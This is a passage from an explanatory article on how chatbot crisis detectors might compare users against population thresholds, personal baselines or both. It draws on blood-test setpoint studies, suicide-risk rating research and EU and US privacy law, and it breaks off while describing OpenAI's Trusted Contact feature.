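By a common rule of thumb, a value below about 0.6 favours personal comparison, and a value above 1.4 means a population range should work well. This is because the value affects how far a person can move from their usual level before crossing a population limit. The table below assumes bell curves, a population range that covers 95% of readings, and a person whose usual level is the population average.

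| Index of individuality | Change needed to cross the population limit, in the person's own standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.8 |
| 0.6 | 3.8 |
| 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 1.4 | 2.4 |

A personal limit would be at about 2 whatever the index. At an index of 1.4, the personal limit and the population range are almost equally sensitive, so a personal history adds little. At 0.3, the population range misses all but very large changes.

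A low index also causes false alarms among healthy people whose usual level is near the edge of the population range. At an index of 0.6, someone whose usual level is two between-person standard deviations above average would exceed the upper limit on almost a third of their healthy readings.

Flatland and colleagues illustrate both extremes with 14 cats tested over six weeks. Each cat's average sodium level was between 151.5 and 155 mmol/L, so a personal range for each cat would look much like the population range. Average creatinine, a measure of kidney function, varied more, from 1.1 to 2.0 mg/dL. A cat that averaged 1.1 could have a large rise in creatinine and still look normal against the population range.

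Flatland and colleagues recommend inverting the index, dividing between-person variation by within-person variation, so that a high number means high individuality. The cut-offs then become 1.67 and 0.7. An index of 1.8 therefore favours a population range under the older definition and a personal range under the newer one.

The index does not measure whether the differences between people are harmless. If users differ widely in how often they mention death, the index will be low and will seem to favour personal comparison. But some users may mention death more often because they are in more danger, and a personal z-score removes that information.

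### Twenty years of blood counts

The best evidence that people have stable individual baselines comes from blood tests. Foy, Petherbridge and colleagues studied the complete blood count, a routine test of red cells, white cells and platelets, using records from 2002 to 2021 at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. Their paper, *Hematologic setpoints are a stable and patient-specific deep phenotype* (2023), later appeared in *Nature*.

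The main group in *Utilizing the stability of individual homeostatic setpoints over time* (Aarsand, 2025) was more than 12,000 adult outpatients. Each had at least five blood counts taken more than 30 days from any other blood test, and over 80% had more than ten. The researchers estimated each person's usual level, or *setpoint*, by fitting up to three overlapping bell curves to that person's results and taking the centre of the largest. This prevented occasional results from periods of illness from distorting the setpoint.

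Over 20 years, within-person variation was 30–70% as large as between-person variation, and for most markers the index of individuality was below 0.5. This within-person variation was close to what earlier studies had found over weeks or months. Ageing shifted most markers by less than 1% per decade.

*Redefining Normal* (American Scientist, 2025), Foy's account of the work for general readers, uses platelets as an example. The population range is about 150 to 400 billion per litre, but someone whose setpoint is 200 billion might have a personal range of 150 to 250 billion. A count of 300 billion would be unusual for that person but would appear as normal on a standard report.

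The setpoints were also distinctive. For the average patient, only 2% of the other patients had all nine setpoints within that patient's personal ranges. A single marker distinguishes people much less well. If the nine markers were independent, each would need to rule out only about a third of the other patients to produce the 2% figure.

The researchers tested whether departing from the setpoint mattered for health. They estimated each patient's white-cell setpoint from 2002–2006 and compared it with the patient's worst result in 2007. Mortality within a year was highest, at 6.9%, among people with a high setpoint and a low current count. It was 4.5% among people with a low setpoint and a high current count. For all but one marker, a result outside the personal range was associated with a larger increase in 10-year mortality than a result outside the hospital's standard range, though not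 all the differences were statistically significant.

This is good support for personal comparison, but the same study shows why the level itself matters. People with high white-cell setpoints were more likely to develop type 2 diabetes, and nearly twice as likely to die of any cause, as similar people with low ones. Mass General Brigham's *Personalized Blood Count Could Lead to Early Intervention for Common Diseases* reports that setpoints separated people by risk about as well as common screening factors do, with two- to four-fold differences between groups for several diseases. A detector that looked only for change would treat a stable, high white-cell count as normal and miss that risk.

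The study also selected somewhat for stability, because the researchers excluded anyone who had spent more than 48 hours in hospital or died before the end of the period. And Aarsand, who is enthusiastic about personal ranges, says there is still no proof that using them improves patients' outcomes.

Blood counts show that an individual baseline can work very well when the underlying process is stable. The body actively regulates its blood cells, but nothing comparable holds a person's bedtime or writing style near a fixed level for 20 years. A new job or a new baby can change both within a week, so a chatbot company would have to find out whether its own signals are stable enough.

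### What a baseline needs

A baseline needs enough readings, and the number depends on how much the measure varies. Flatland and colleagues give a formula for estimating someone's usual level to within a chosen percentage *D*, with 95% confidence:

*n* = (1.96 × √(CV<sub>I</sub>² + CV<sub>A</sub>²) / *D*)²

Many blood measures in animals need only two to four samples to estimate an individual's baseline, but a dog's triglycerides, a type of blood fat, need 50. Behaviour may also need many samples. If the number of messages someone sends varies by 40% from day to day, estimating their daily average to within 10% takes 62 days of data.

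The readings must also come from a stable period. Coskun checks for outliers and trends before calculating a range, and Aarsand warns against measures that follow a trend or a biological rhythm. Sleep and messaging follow weekly rhythms, so a Saturday night may look alarming next to an average of weekdays. A baseline from a period when the person was already unwell is a more serious problem, because it includes illness in what counts as normal.

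A person's baseline can change for reasons other than a new illness. Foy and colleagues found that menopause, pregnancy and the removal of the spleen all shifted blood-count setpoints. A system that kept the old baseline after such an event would keep flagging the person's new normal. It would have to establish a new baseline, but it may have no way to tell a new normal from the start of an illness.

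Measurements must also be taken under comparable conditions. Laboratories change their equipment over the years, and a chatbot's measurements can change just as easily. Someone who moves from a laptop to a phone may write shorter messages, and an updated classifier may score the same words differently. If a family shares an account, the system may flag a change of mood when only the typist has changed.

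Then there is the cold start. When a system has to estimate both the average and the spread from one person's readings, the 95% range is extremely wide at first:

| Earlier readings | Limits, in standard deviations either side of the average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 2.1 |

With two readings, almost nothing would count as unusual. Coskun considers five readings enough to calculate a person's own range, but its limits are still about 50% wider than they will eventually become. A user who opens a chatbot once a week would take more than a month to reach five readings and more than half a year to reach 30.

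Estimating the spread from other people's readings, as in the glucose example, shortens the wait, but the system still needs some of the person's own readings to estimate their average. Until it has them, it must rely on a population threshold.

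## The case for combining personal history with population data

A system can start with a threshold based on what is typical of people in general and gradually adjust it towards what is typical of one person as that person's history grows. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*, and it is the simplest form of the combined approach.

### How much weight a short history deserves

Suppose a classifier gives each user a weekly score from 0 to 100 for how bleak their messages are. Users' usual levels average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. Each user's weekly scores vary around their usual level with a standard deviation of 15. A new user's first four scores average 70. This person may usually be much gloomier than most users, or may be fairly typical and have had a bad month.

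Partial pooling puts the estimate somewhere in between:

estimated usual level = *w* × own average + (1 − *w*) × population average

*w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²/*n*)

Here τ is the between-person spread (10), σ is the within-person spread (15) and *n* is the number of readings. The term σ²/*n* is the uncertainty in an average of *n* readings. The weight on personal history therefore rises as readings accumulate, fastest for measures with a low index of individuality. If σ were half of τ, a single reading would get a weight of 0.8.

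The table follows the new user, assuming the scores keep averaging 70. The last two columns give the typical (root-mean-square) error across all users.

| Readings | *w* | Estimated usual level | Typical error, own average only | Typical error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0 | no estimate | 10.0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 56.2 | 15.0 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 62.8 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 66.3 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
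| 30 | 0.93 | 68.6 | 2.7 | 2.6 |

The population average alone would give a typical error of 10, no matter how long the user's history is. Partial pooling is more accurate than either the population average or the personal history alone once there is any history, and it gives a usable estimate during the cold start.

That advantage is an average over all users, and people far from the population average may not benefit. If the new user's true level is 70, the typical error after four readings is 8.7 with partial pooling and 7.5 without it. With partial pooling, the system would underestimate how gloomy this person usually is and would be too quick to flag an ordinary week.

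The population's influence also fades as readings accumulate, to a weight of only 0.07 at 30 readings. That low weight is right if the person has been well throughout, but if they have been in trouble for all 30 weeks, the estimate of 68.6 treats the trouble as normal. Partial pooling makes up for a lack of data, but it does little about baseline contamination once the history is long.

A system can pool the spread the same way it pools the average. In Coskun's glucose example, the spread came entirely from other people.

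### Comparing users with their peers

The formula includes a population average, so the designer must choose the population. Security software often uses a person's colleagues. Companies monitor staff logons for signs of a stolen account, and connecting to 40 machines in an hour may be alarming for an accountant but routine for a network administrator.

In *Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling*, Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues (2022) tried this on 7,504 employees of one large organisation. They counted how many different machines each person logged on to in an hour, because an intruder exploring a network tends to try many. They fitted their models to 20 days of data, then flagged any count in the next seven days that was above a model's 99% range.

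A model with one expected rate for everyone flagged 1.10% of the 439,689 counts, or about 4,800. Allowing the rate to vary with the hour and day of the week reduced this to 0.70%. The best models also sorted employees into eight groups by the machines they used, and accounted for how they logged on. These models flagged 0.57%, or about 2,500. Groups based on human resources records did almost as well, at 0.60%, even though people with the same job title can do quite different work.

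These figures show that the number of alerts fell, but not that detection improved. The researchers had no record of which alerts were real attacks, so they preferred the models that raised the fewest, and by that standard a detector that never raised an alert would have ranked first. They also say the method helps with the cold start, but they dropped anyone with fewer than ten observations in the first 20 days. Everyone in a group had the same expected rate, so an employee's own history affected only which group they joined.

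Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data*, describe a fuller combination, with separate baselines for each user, job role and device, and a comparison with peers. They tested a reduced version on public data that included logons by a team hired to simulate attacks. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.73, while two simple detectors scored 0.76. The researchers do not claim that their framework detects attacks better than existing methods.

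Peer comparison should still help when many people's scores change at once. If a classifier update raises everyone's bleakness score by five points, individual baselines may trigger many flags, while a comparison with peers would show that no one's score has risen relative to the others.

Choosing the peers is difficult for a chatbot because it usually has no equivalent of a job title, and groups based on behaviour could hide danger. Ana, who has sent bleak messages for two years, might end up in a group of users who all write that way. She would look ordinary there, even if the whole group were at high risk.

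### Borrowing data from similar users

A more flexible method gives every other user a weight instead of selecting a group. Yang, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Digital Health Modeling with Adaptive Support Users*, first train a neural network on everyone's data and use it to make a numerical profile of each person. They then train a separate model for each user to predict that user's data and, with less weight, the data of people with similar profiles. A third term in the training objective penalises the model for processing a dissimilar person's data the same way that person's own model does. The method adjusts the other users' weights during training.

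The researchers tested this on six tasks from four datasets. The tasks included predicting loneliness, mood, the rise in glucose after a meal, and how efficiently someone would sleep the next night. They trained the models on the first half of each person's record and tested them on the second half. Errors were up to 10% lower than with other methods on large datasets and about 25% lower when data was scarce. This fits the pooling formula, in which other people's data matters most when a person's own history is short.

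However, none of the tasks involved detecting a crisis. A better forecast of tonight's sleep helps a detector only if departures from the forecast are signs of trouble. A new user also has no behavioural profile to match, so the system would have to use something like age or the population average instead.

### Rating level and change separately

Partial pooling and similar-user methods produce a single expected value. Some clinicians who assess suicide risk prefer to make two separate comparisons, one with other people and one with the person's own past.

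Pisani, Murrie and Silverman (2015), in *Reformulating Suicide Risk Formulation*, object to labels such as "low" and "high" risk because they are ambiguous. A patient who counts as high-risk at a college counselling centre might count as low-risk on a psychiatric ward. They suggest two judgements instead, adapting a distinction from research on violence. *Risk status* is a person's risk compared with that of a stated group. *Risk state* is the person's current risk compared with their own earlier risk.

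Their teaching case is Mr Colban, who is 54. On a routine questionnaire he reports thinking nearly every day that he would be better off dead. Six months earlier he had found his wife in bed with his best friend and had driven his car into a concrete wall. He drinks with friends almost daily and owns a gun, but he denies that he would kill himself and agrees to let a relative keep the gun. His doctors judge his risk status to be higher than the general population's, similar to that of the clinic's depressed outpatients, and lower than that of the patients they admit. His risk state is higher than before he discovered the affair but about the same as it has been since, and the only new event is that he reported these thoughts on a questionnaire.

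Mr Colban would not seem unusual against an individual baseline from the past three months, but he would show a large change against one from the previous year. Combining individual and population data therefore requires choosing a comparison period as well as a comparison group, and a single blended score hides both choices.

The doctors also list who could help Mr Colban in a crisis and what could quickly make things worse, such as his wife leaving. Pisani and colleagues want these judgements to guide the choice of help, and say the goal is not to predict suicide. For long-term prediction, they think the worst point in a person's past would probably be more useful than comparing the person's current state with their baseline.

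In a related system, clinicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) give separate ratings of low, intermediate or high for *acute risk*, which covers minutes to days, and *chronic risk*, which covers longer periods. *Therapeutic risk management of the suicidal patient*, by Wortzel, Homaifar and colleagues, proposed this approach to describe both how severe a risk is and how long it lasts. A patient has high acute risk if they are suicidal and can't stay safe without outside support. Acute risk and risk state both describe the present, but an acute rating works more like a population threshold because this criterion doesn't refer to what is usual for the patient.

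Ratings of acute and chronic risk can differ a lot. *Effectiveness of generative AI-large language models' recognition of veteran suicide risk* (Lauderdale, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini on four invented veterans whom 42 clinicians had rated in an earlier study. The clinicians had judged one to have high acute and low chronic risk, and another to have intermediate acute and high chronic risk. They were more likely to recommend hospital or intensive treatment for cases with higher acute ratings. The models' treatment recommendations followed chronic risk instead, and ChatGPT-4o recommended hospital for all four. Those models are long out of date, and four cases are very few. But the mistake would matter in any system with two scores, because someone with a long history of risk doesn't necessarily need an emergency response today.

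### How well the separate ratings predict suicide

The best evidence on the VA's ratings comes from *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration* (Saulnier, Bagge and colleagues, 2025), which followed up 269,374 evaluations of 153,736 patients. If the ratings worked as intended, the acute rating should be the better guide to risk over the next month, and the chronic rating to risk over the next year.

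| Rating, compared with low | Suicide rate within 30 days | Suicide rate within a year |
|---|---|---|
| High acute risk | 3.2 times as high | 2.7 times as high |
| High chronic risk | 3.8 times as high | 3.9 times as high |

The chronic rating did at least as well over both periods. Only 144 evaluations were followed by suicide within 30 days, so the 30-day figures are uncertain, but they contain no evidence that the acute rating better identified imminent danger. Half of those 144 evaluations had a low acute rating, and only about one in 800 evaluations with a high acute rating was followed by suicide within 30 days.

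After the researchers adjusted for demographics, diagnoses and the other answers on the form, neither rating was significantly associated with suicide within 30 days. A high chronic rating was still associated with a 74% higher suicide rate over a year. This is a strict test, because clinicians base their ratings partly on those other answers. Treatment may also have weakened the results, since a high rating may lead to a hospital stay that prevents a suicide.

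The two ratings together were somewhat informative about suicide risk. Patients rated low on both had the lowest suicide rate, and the rate rose with each step up in the combined ratings. Even so, 133 of the 385 people who died by suicide had an evaluation with low ratings on both.

Some psychiatrists would abandon this kind of rating. Huber, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Risk is dead. Long live risk*, welcome NHS England guidance that rejects tools for sorting patients into risk categories, but complain that it still requires a "risk formulation", which they think undermines its message. The status and state model has little evidence behind it. *The implementation of a zero-suicide framework* describes its use in an Australian mental health service for children and young people, and acknowledges that alternatives to risk categories lack an evidence base. Pisani and colleagues themselves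 wrote that the reliability of their comparisons still needed testing.

Using two scores lets a chatbot respond differently to different users. It might help Ana, whose score is high but steady, find long-term support, and ask Ben what has happened if his score changes suddenly. If the designer needs a single flag, the rule for combining the scores strongly affects how many users are wrongly flagged or missed. Suppose each score wrongly flags 1% of healthy users, and the errors are independent. Flagging anyone who exceeds either limit would wrongly flag about 2% of healthy users, while requiring both would wrongly flag 0.01%. But the stricter rule would miss Ana as long as her score stayed steady, and would miss Ben if his score rose sharply from a very low level.

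### NORMA: a combined range for blood tests

Laboratory medicine provides a much larger test of combining the two kinds of data. *Learning Normal Representations for Blood Biomarkers* (Shah, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared population, personal and combined ranges on nearly 2 billion results from 30 routine blood tests, taken from more than 1.6 million people.

The combined ranges come from NORMA, a transformer, the type of neural network that most chatbots use. It learned to predict a patient's next result from their age, sex and earlier results, using 3.4 million sequences from two sets of American medical records. Each earlier result was labeled low, normal or high by the population range. During training, the model also received the label of the result it was predicting, so it learned what a patient's next result tends to be when it is normal and when it is not.

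To get a patient's range, the researchers give NORMA the patient's history and set the next label to "normal", even if the next result is likely to be abnormal. "Normal" here means inside the population range, which doesn't rule out disease. The central 95% of the model's predictions becomes the patient's range. If someone's glucose has been too high for years, partial pooling would gradually raise the range to fit the high readings. NORMA instead estimates what a normal reading would be for that patient, so the population range still affects the patient's range however long the history is. The ranges stop narrowing after about 30 readings.

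The researchers tested NORMA on three groups of patients whose data was not in its training set. The last three columns give the share of results that each method flagged as abnormal.

| Cohort | Patients | Setting | Population range | Combined range | Personal range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clalit, Israel | 1,450,862 | Outpatient tests over two decades | 29.6% | 39.1% | 46.8% |
| eICU, United States | 98,432 | Intensive care in 208 hospitals | 50.2% | 55.8% | 68.1% |
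| INSPIRE, South Korea | 51,159 | Surgery at one hospital | 35.1% | 42.5% | 57.0% |

The study's rules guaranteed part of this pattern. All three methods counted any result outside the population range as abnormal, so using the population range alone could never flag more results than the other two methods. Those two methods would also still flag a healthy person whose usual level is just outside the population range. The study therefore tested personal history as an addition to a common threshold and can't show how well it would work as a replacement.

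Results inside the population range allow a fairer comparison of the combined and personal ranges. The combined range flagged 12 of every 100 such results in Clalit, 9 in intensive care and 14 in the surgical patients. The personal range flagged 27, 37 and 34, respectively. A range that covers 95% of a stable person's results should flag about 5 of every 100.

Some of this excess probably comes from how the researchers calculated the personal range. They used Foy and colleagues' method, which sets limits two standard deviations either side of the setpoint, and accepted as few as five readings. For a perfectly stable person with five readings, those limits would flag about 14% of later results, because both the average and the spread are uncertain. A personal range with wider limits for short histories might have done much better, but the study did not include one.

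### What happened to the flagged patients

The researchers then looked at patients whose result was inside the population range but outside one of the other ranges. The table shows how many of every 100 flagged patients had each outcome.

| Cohort and outcome | Combined range | Personal range |
|---|---|---|
| Clalit: death within ten years | 30 | 24 |
| Clalit: chronic kidney disease | 46 | 39 |
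| Clalit: type 2 diabetes | 80 | 75 |
| eICU: death in hospital | 13 | 10 |
| eICU: acute kidney injury | 16 | 15 |
| eICU: more than seven days in intensive care | 27 | 23 |
| eICU: sepsis | 17 | 18 |

In the surgical group, the combined range flagged 6 more unplanned intensive care admissions per 100 patients than the personal range did, as well as one more death and one more infection.

Flags from the combined range were usually more accurate, but the personal range had higher sensitivity because it flagged many more people. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of using population data from the benefit of flagging fewer people.

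In intensive care, 9.8% of patients with a normal potassium level died in hospital, compared with 12% of those flagged by the combined range. The average of sensitivity and specificity is 0.5 for a detector that guesses. For deaths in intensive care, the combined range scored between 0.46 and 0.54 on every blood test except one with only 11 patients. It did better on some tests in the surgical group, where 1.4% of patients with a normal sodium level died in hospital, compared with 2% of those flagged by the personal range and 7% of those flagged by the combined range.

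Overall, the combined range was no better than the population range at predicting who would die sooner. The researchers measured this with the *concordance index*, the chance that a model correctly ranks two patients by risk. In Clalit, the index was 0.752 for the combined range, 0.758 for the population range and 0.748 for the personal range. The combined and population ranges were even closer in the other two groups, with the population range slightly ahead in both. All the models also included age and sex, which may account for much of the accuracy.

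Shah and colleagues argue that the combined range is useful because it flags people whose results are normal by the population range, in some cases early. In Clalit, 49% of the results flagged by the combined range were followed by a population-range flag, typically 8.7 months later. Earlier warning could be useful for slow diseases, but the study was retrospective, and nobody has yet shown that acting on the extra flags improves care.

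Population data can stabilize a personal estimate only if it is good data about the right population. In the study, NORMA had very little training data on mean platelet volume, a measure of platelet size. It flagged 88% of those results in Clalit, while the personal range flagged 31%.

The researchers excluded patients whose personal average was outside the population range, to keep existing illness out of the personal baselines. NORMA's design should help those patients most, so its main theoretical advantage over partial pooling remains largely untested.

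### From blood tests to behaviour

The pooling formula works for behaviour as well as for blood, provided a designer can estimate the two spreads. Trusting a short history is also dangerous with behaviour, and probably more so for habits that vary a lot from week to week. Some behavioural detectors already combine the two kinds of data. For example, the Fitbit detector for depression and anxiety applied a common threshold to data rescaled for each person.

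Just, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026), in *The challenges of implementing hybrid baselines*, support combining an adaptive personal baseline with fixed thresholds for behaviour. They point out that the same frequency of hallucinations can be an improvement for one patient and a deterioration for another. But they also explain that the approach is harder to apply outside the laboratory, because a behavioural measurement is often only loosely related to the condition it is meant to reveal, and researchers usually have no definite record of the person's true state to check it against.

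NORMA is hard to copy for chatbot users because it depends on an agreed normal range for every test, and there is no agreed healthy range for how late someone sends messages or how bleak they sound. A designer could ask users to fill out questionnaires regularly and treat periods with good scores as healthy, but people in crisis may skip them or answer dishonestly. Shah and colleagues could also look up deaths and diagnoses in medical records, while a chatbot company seldom finds out what happened to a user who stopped writing.

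Repeated measurement can itself change behaviour. Just and colleagues note that people get better at tasks as they become familiar with them, so a rising score may reflect practice. A chatbot user who has seen a crisis banner may similarly avoid the words that triggered it, and their score would then fall without any improvement in their state.

The acceptable number of flags is also much lower for a chatbot than for a blood test. A doctor can glance at an abnormal blood result and ignore it, and the outcomes in the Clalit study were common, whereas crises are rare among chatbot users. In a population of a million users, perhaps 700 would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If a combined approach added flags at the Clalit rate of 12 per 100, it would flag about 120,000 more people that week. A chatbot would need much wider personal limits than NORMA's, so it would miss some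 of the early warnings.

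## The case against keeping a history of the user's states

People who hold the fourth position object to the stored history that individual baselines and combined approaches need. A baseline for mood or crisis is a lasting record of someone's mental health that a system has inferred. The person may never have told anyone they were depressed. They may not know the record exists, and it may be wrong.

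Much of the published criticism is about detecting suicide risk at all, so it also applies to population thresholds. But some objections apply only to the record of a user's past states that a baseline requires. A system with a population threshold can score each message and then discard it.

### What can happen to the record

The record can leak, and a user can't change a leaked history of suicidal thoughts the way they could change a leaked password. In 2020 a blackmailer who had stolen patient records from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, demanded money from the patients and threatened to publish their therapists' notes.

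A court can also demand a history of the user's states. In 2025 an American judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted. In a custody dispute, a chart of one parent's worst weeks would be much easier to use than thousands of raw messages.

A company could also reuse the history for other purposes. Under the European legal principle of *purpose limitation*, a company that collects data for one purpose can't freely use it for another. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, opposed a plan to weaken this principle by treating research as compatible with whatever purpose the data originally served. The plan also widened the definition of research, and EDRi feared the new definition would cover large-scale commercial AI development. Under such a rule, a company might argue that it could use a baseline meant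 for preventing suicide to improve its products. Crisis Text Line, a helpline in the United States, did something similar when it shared data from its conversations, without names, with a company that sold customer-service software. It stopped in 2022 after a public outcry.

Removing names may not make a baseline anonymous, because a person's usual levels can be distinctive, as blood-count setpoints are. Someone's average bedtime, message length and mood might together identify them in the same way, though behaviour is less stable than blood counts.

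Finally, people who know about the record may stop confiding in the chatbot. Suppose a baseline raises a detector's sensitivity from 80% to 90% among people who write openly. If more than one in nine people in crisis stopped confiding because of the record, the detector would catch fewer people in crisis than before. Those who stopped confiding would also lose any help the chatbot could have given in its ordinary replies.

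The number of people who would disclose less to a system that keeps a history is uncertain, and it probably depends at least as much on what happens after a flag as on the history itself. Someone who fears a visit from the police has a reason to hide suicidal thoughts even from a system with no memory.

### Facebook's suicide detection in Europe

European regulators have already weighed some of these objections. In 2014 Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity, launched an app called Radar that scanned tweets for phrases such as "tired of being alone" and alerted followers who had signed up. The charity withdrew it within days after a public backlash. Britain's data protection regulator later judged it "unlikely to be compliant" with the law, according to *Facebook's suicide alert tool isn't coming to the EU. Here's why*.

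Facebook's system was much larger. It gave nearly every post a score between zero and one, and human reviewers could send the person information about getting help or call emergency services. *Here’s why Facebook’s suicide-screening tool is used in the US*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, as saying the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year.

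According to The London Economic, John Torous, a psychiatrist who studies digital health, objected that the company was bypassing peer-reviewed science and the protections that human research subjects normally have. Little was known about the reviewers' qualifications or about what happened after the calls. This is a fair criticism, because the figure of 3,500, like OpenAI's count of police referrals, doesn't show what happened afterward. The harm from a mistaken call also varies by country, and in some countries attempting suicide is still a crime.

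Facebook left the EU out when it expanded the system in 2017. In early 2019 it took a plan for Europe to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Facebook's main privacy regulator in the EU. The commission's *Annual Report 2020* (2021) describes a tool that would monitor posts and interactions on Facebook and Instagram, identify users at risk, and pass their details to police and voluntary organisations. The commission questioned the legal basis for this and the safeguards for sensitive data, and suggested that Facebook consult public health authorities first. Helen Dixon, who led the commission, said in The Journal's *'Needed further thinking'* that the project needed more analysis.

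In late 2020 Facebook proposed using the tool only to enforce its content rules, and the commission had no significant concerns about that. *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (Mosseri, 2020) explains that in the EU the system could make a post less visible, or delete it if the system's confidence that it broke the rules was very high. But it could not send the post to a human reviewer who might get the person help. Britain allowed human review from April 2022, when Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, described the EU as the only exception. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, now states in *Suicide prevention* that it can use the technology to get people timely help "in many countries".

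So for at least some years, Facebook could scan Europeans' posts for signs of suicide but could not act on those signs to help anyone. To show what Europeans might be losing, Mosseri pointed out that in the United States the detection technology had found more than 80% of the accounts that the company referred to local organisations and emergency services over three months in 2020. Emer Higgins, an Irish member of parliament, argued in Fine Gael's *Higgins calls for greater balance between user mental health and privacy rights* (2021) that users' mental health deserved as much weight as their data protection. Deleting a post could also do harm, since a friend who might have offered help would never see it.

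The commission's position is still coherent, because hiding a post requires Facebook to judge only the post. The original plan required Facebook to judge that a particular person was suicidal and share that judgement with outsiders. By the same reasoning, an individual baseline is harder to justify than a threshold for single messages, because it is by design a judgement about a person.

### What European data protection law allows

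The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies from processing health data unless a listed exception applies. The data need not come from a doctor. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that information that reveals a sensitive fact only through inference has the same protection. A baseline of how depressed someone seems is therefore probably health data, even if the system calculates it only from bedtimes and word counts. A legal expert told VICE News that Europe's stricter health rules explained why Facebook didn't offer its tool there.

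The GDPR's exceptions are a poor fit for a baseline. One allows processing to protect someone's life when that person is incapable of consenting. That might cover an emergency call, but hardly the months of recording before it. Another covers substantial public interests that have a basis in law. Facebook had relied on a public interest exemption, but the Data Protection Commission was not satisfied. Explicit consent is the safest choice left, so in practice the GDPR pushes companies to ask users before building a baseline.

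A separate rule, Article 22, restricts decisions made by a machine alone that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban with exceptions such as explicit consent. A slightly gentler reply would not come under this rule, but an automatic call to the police might. Adding a human reviewer avoids the restriction only if the reviewer actually makes the decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. A reviewer who approves every flag would create a similar problem.

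These rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would have made automated decisions easier and treated some data as not personal even if someone could use it to identify an individual. The second change could have affected any baseline stored without a name.

The EU's member states agreed their own position in October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they kept the existing definition of personal data. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi welcomes a compromise text from the member states that dropped the changes to Article 22 and to the definition of research, but still sees risks in what remains.

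One of those risks is that companies reuse the history to train AI. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, writes that the member states would let companies train AI on personal data if they have a "legitimate interest" in doing so, and that people would have a right to object. White adds that the member states' position would also let companies train on sensitive data, subject to safeguards. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate only after that. The existing rules apply until they agree.

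### Whether emotion-recognition law reaches text

The EU's AI Act has rules on systems that infer people's emotions, but they mostly don't cover chatbots that work from text. The act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats the way someone types as biometric data, but not the content of what they write.

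This is odd from a privacy point of view, because a chatbot could read two years of a person's most intimate messages without coming under these rules, but would come under them if it inferred sadness from their typing rhythm. The same applies to tone of voice, so adding a voice mode could change a product's legal position. The Commission also lists heartbeats among behavioural biometrics, so the rules could cover detectors that use heart data from wristbands.

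Even biometric emotion recognition is banned only in workplaces and education. A language-learning app that detects its users' emotions is legal if they choose it for themselves, but a school can't require students to use it. The ban has an exception for medical or safety reasons, but the Commission reads it narrowly. The exception would not cover an employer's system for detecting burnout or depression among staff.

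Outside work and education, emotion recognition counts as *high-risk*, so companies that supply or use it have extra duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the ban's wording mentions emotions but seems to leave out intentions. The Commission interprets the ban as covering both in its guidelines. Whether the ban covers intentions matters for detecting suicidal intent. It is also unclear whether detecting some conditions counts as emotion recognition. Under the guidelines, identifying whether someone is sick does not, yet detecting depression at work is banned.

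The law's treatment of text did not obviously change in 2026. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that new guidelines on high-risk systems also exclude scanning text for illegal content from the rules on sorting people by biometric data. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the simplification measures Parliament approved in June as keeping the law's main provisions.

### American health-data laws

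HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, covers healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. It generally doesn't cover a chatbot that someone uses on their own, even if they only talk to it about their depression.

Some US states have filled part of this gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, protects information about a person's past, present or future physical or mental health, and expressly covers health information that an algorithm infers from other data. A company must get the person's consent to collect such data unless it needs the data to provide a product or service the person has asked for. People can have their data deleted and can sue over violations.

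How this applies to a crisis baseline is uncertain. A company could argue that safety monitoring is a necessary part of a chatbot. A user who only wanted recipes could reply that they never asked for a record of their moods. State laws that require companion chatbots to detect suicidal talk strengthen the company's case for reading current messages much more than its case for keeping a long history.

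### Letting users describe their own warning signs

One alternative is to ask people what a bad week looks like for them. Clinicians already do this in *safety planning*, in which a patient writes a short plan for a future crisis. The plan lists the patient's own warning signs first, then ways of coping, people to contact and steps to make the patient's surroundings safer. Similarly, people can write an *advance statement* while they are well, recording how they want others to treat them if they become ill.

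A chatbot could store a few sentences the user has written instead of a baseline. A user might write that they are in trouble when they stop answering their sister and stay up past 3 a.m., and that the chatbot should then suggest calling a particular friend. This gives the chatbot personal information without having to collect a history first. The user can also read, correct and delete the note, which is seldom possible with a classifier's score.

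The note is still sensitive, and it may be the first thing a prying partner looks for. It also covers only the signs the user has noticed, and someone having a first manic episode has no earlier one to describe. Unless the user reports the signs, the chatbot still has to monitor for them in some way, so the note only narrows what the system looks for.

Users could also set limits, such as excluding some conversations from memory or asking the company to contact a friend before anyone else. A company could honour most of these requests, though probably not a request to do nothing in an emergency.

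### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI began to release Trusted Contact, its opt-in alert to a friend or relative, on May 7, 2026. It works as follows, according to OpenAI's announcement and the help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*:

1. The user names one adult and provides an email address and, optionally, a phone number.
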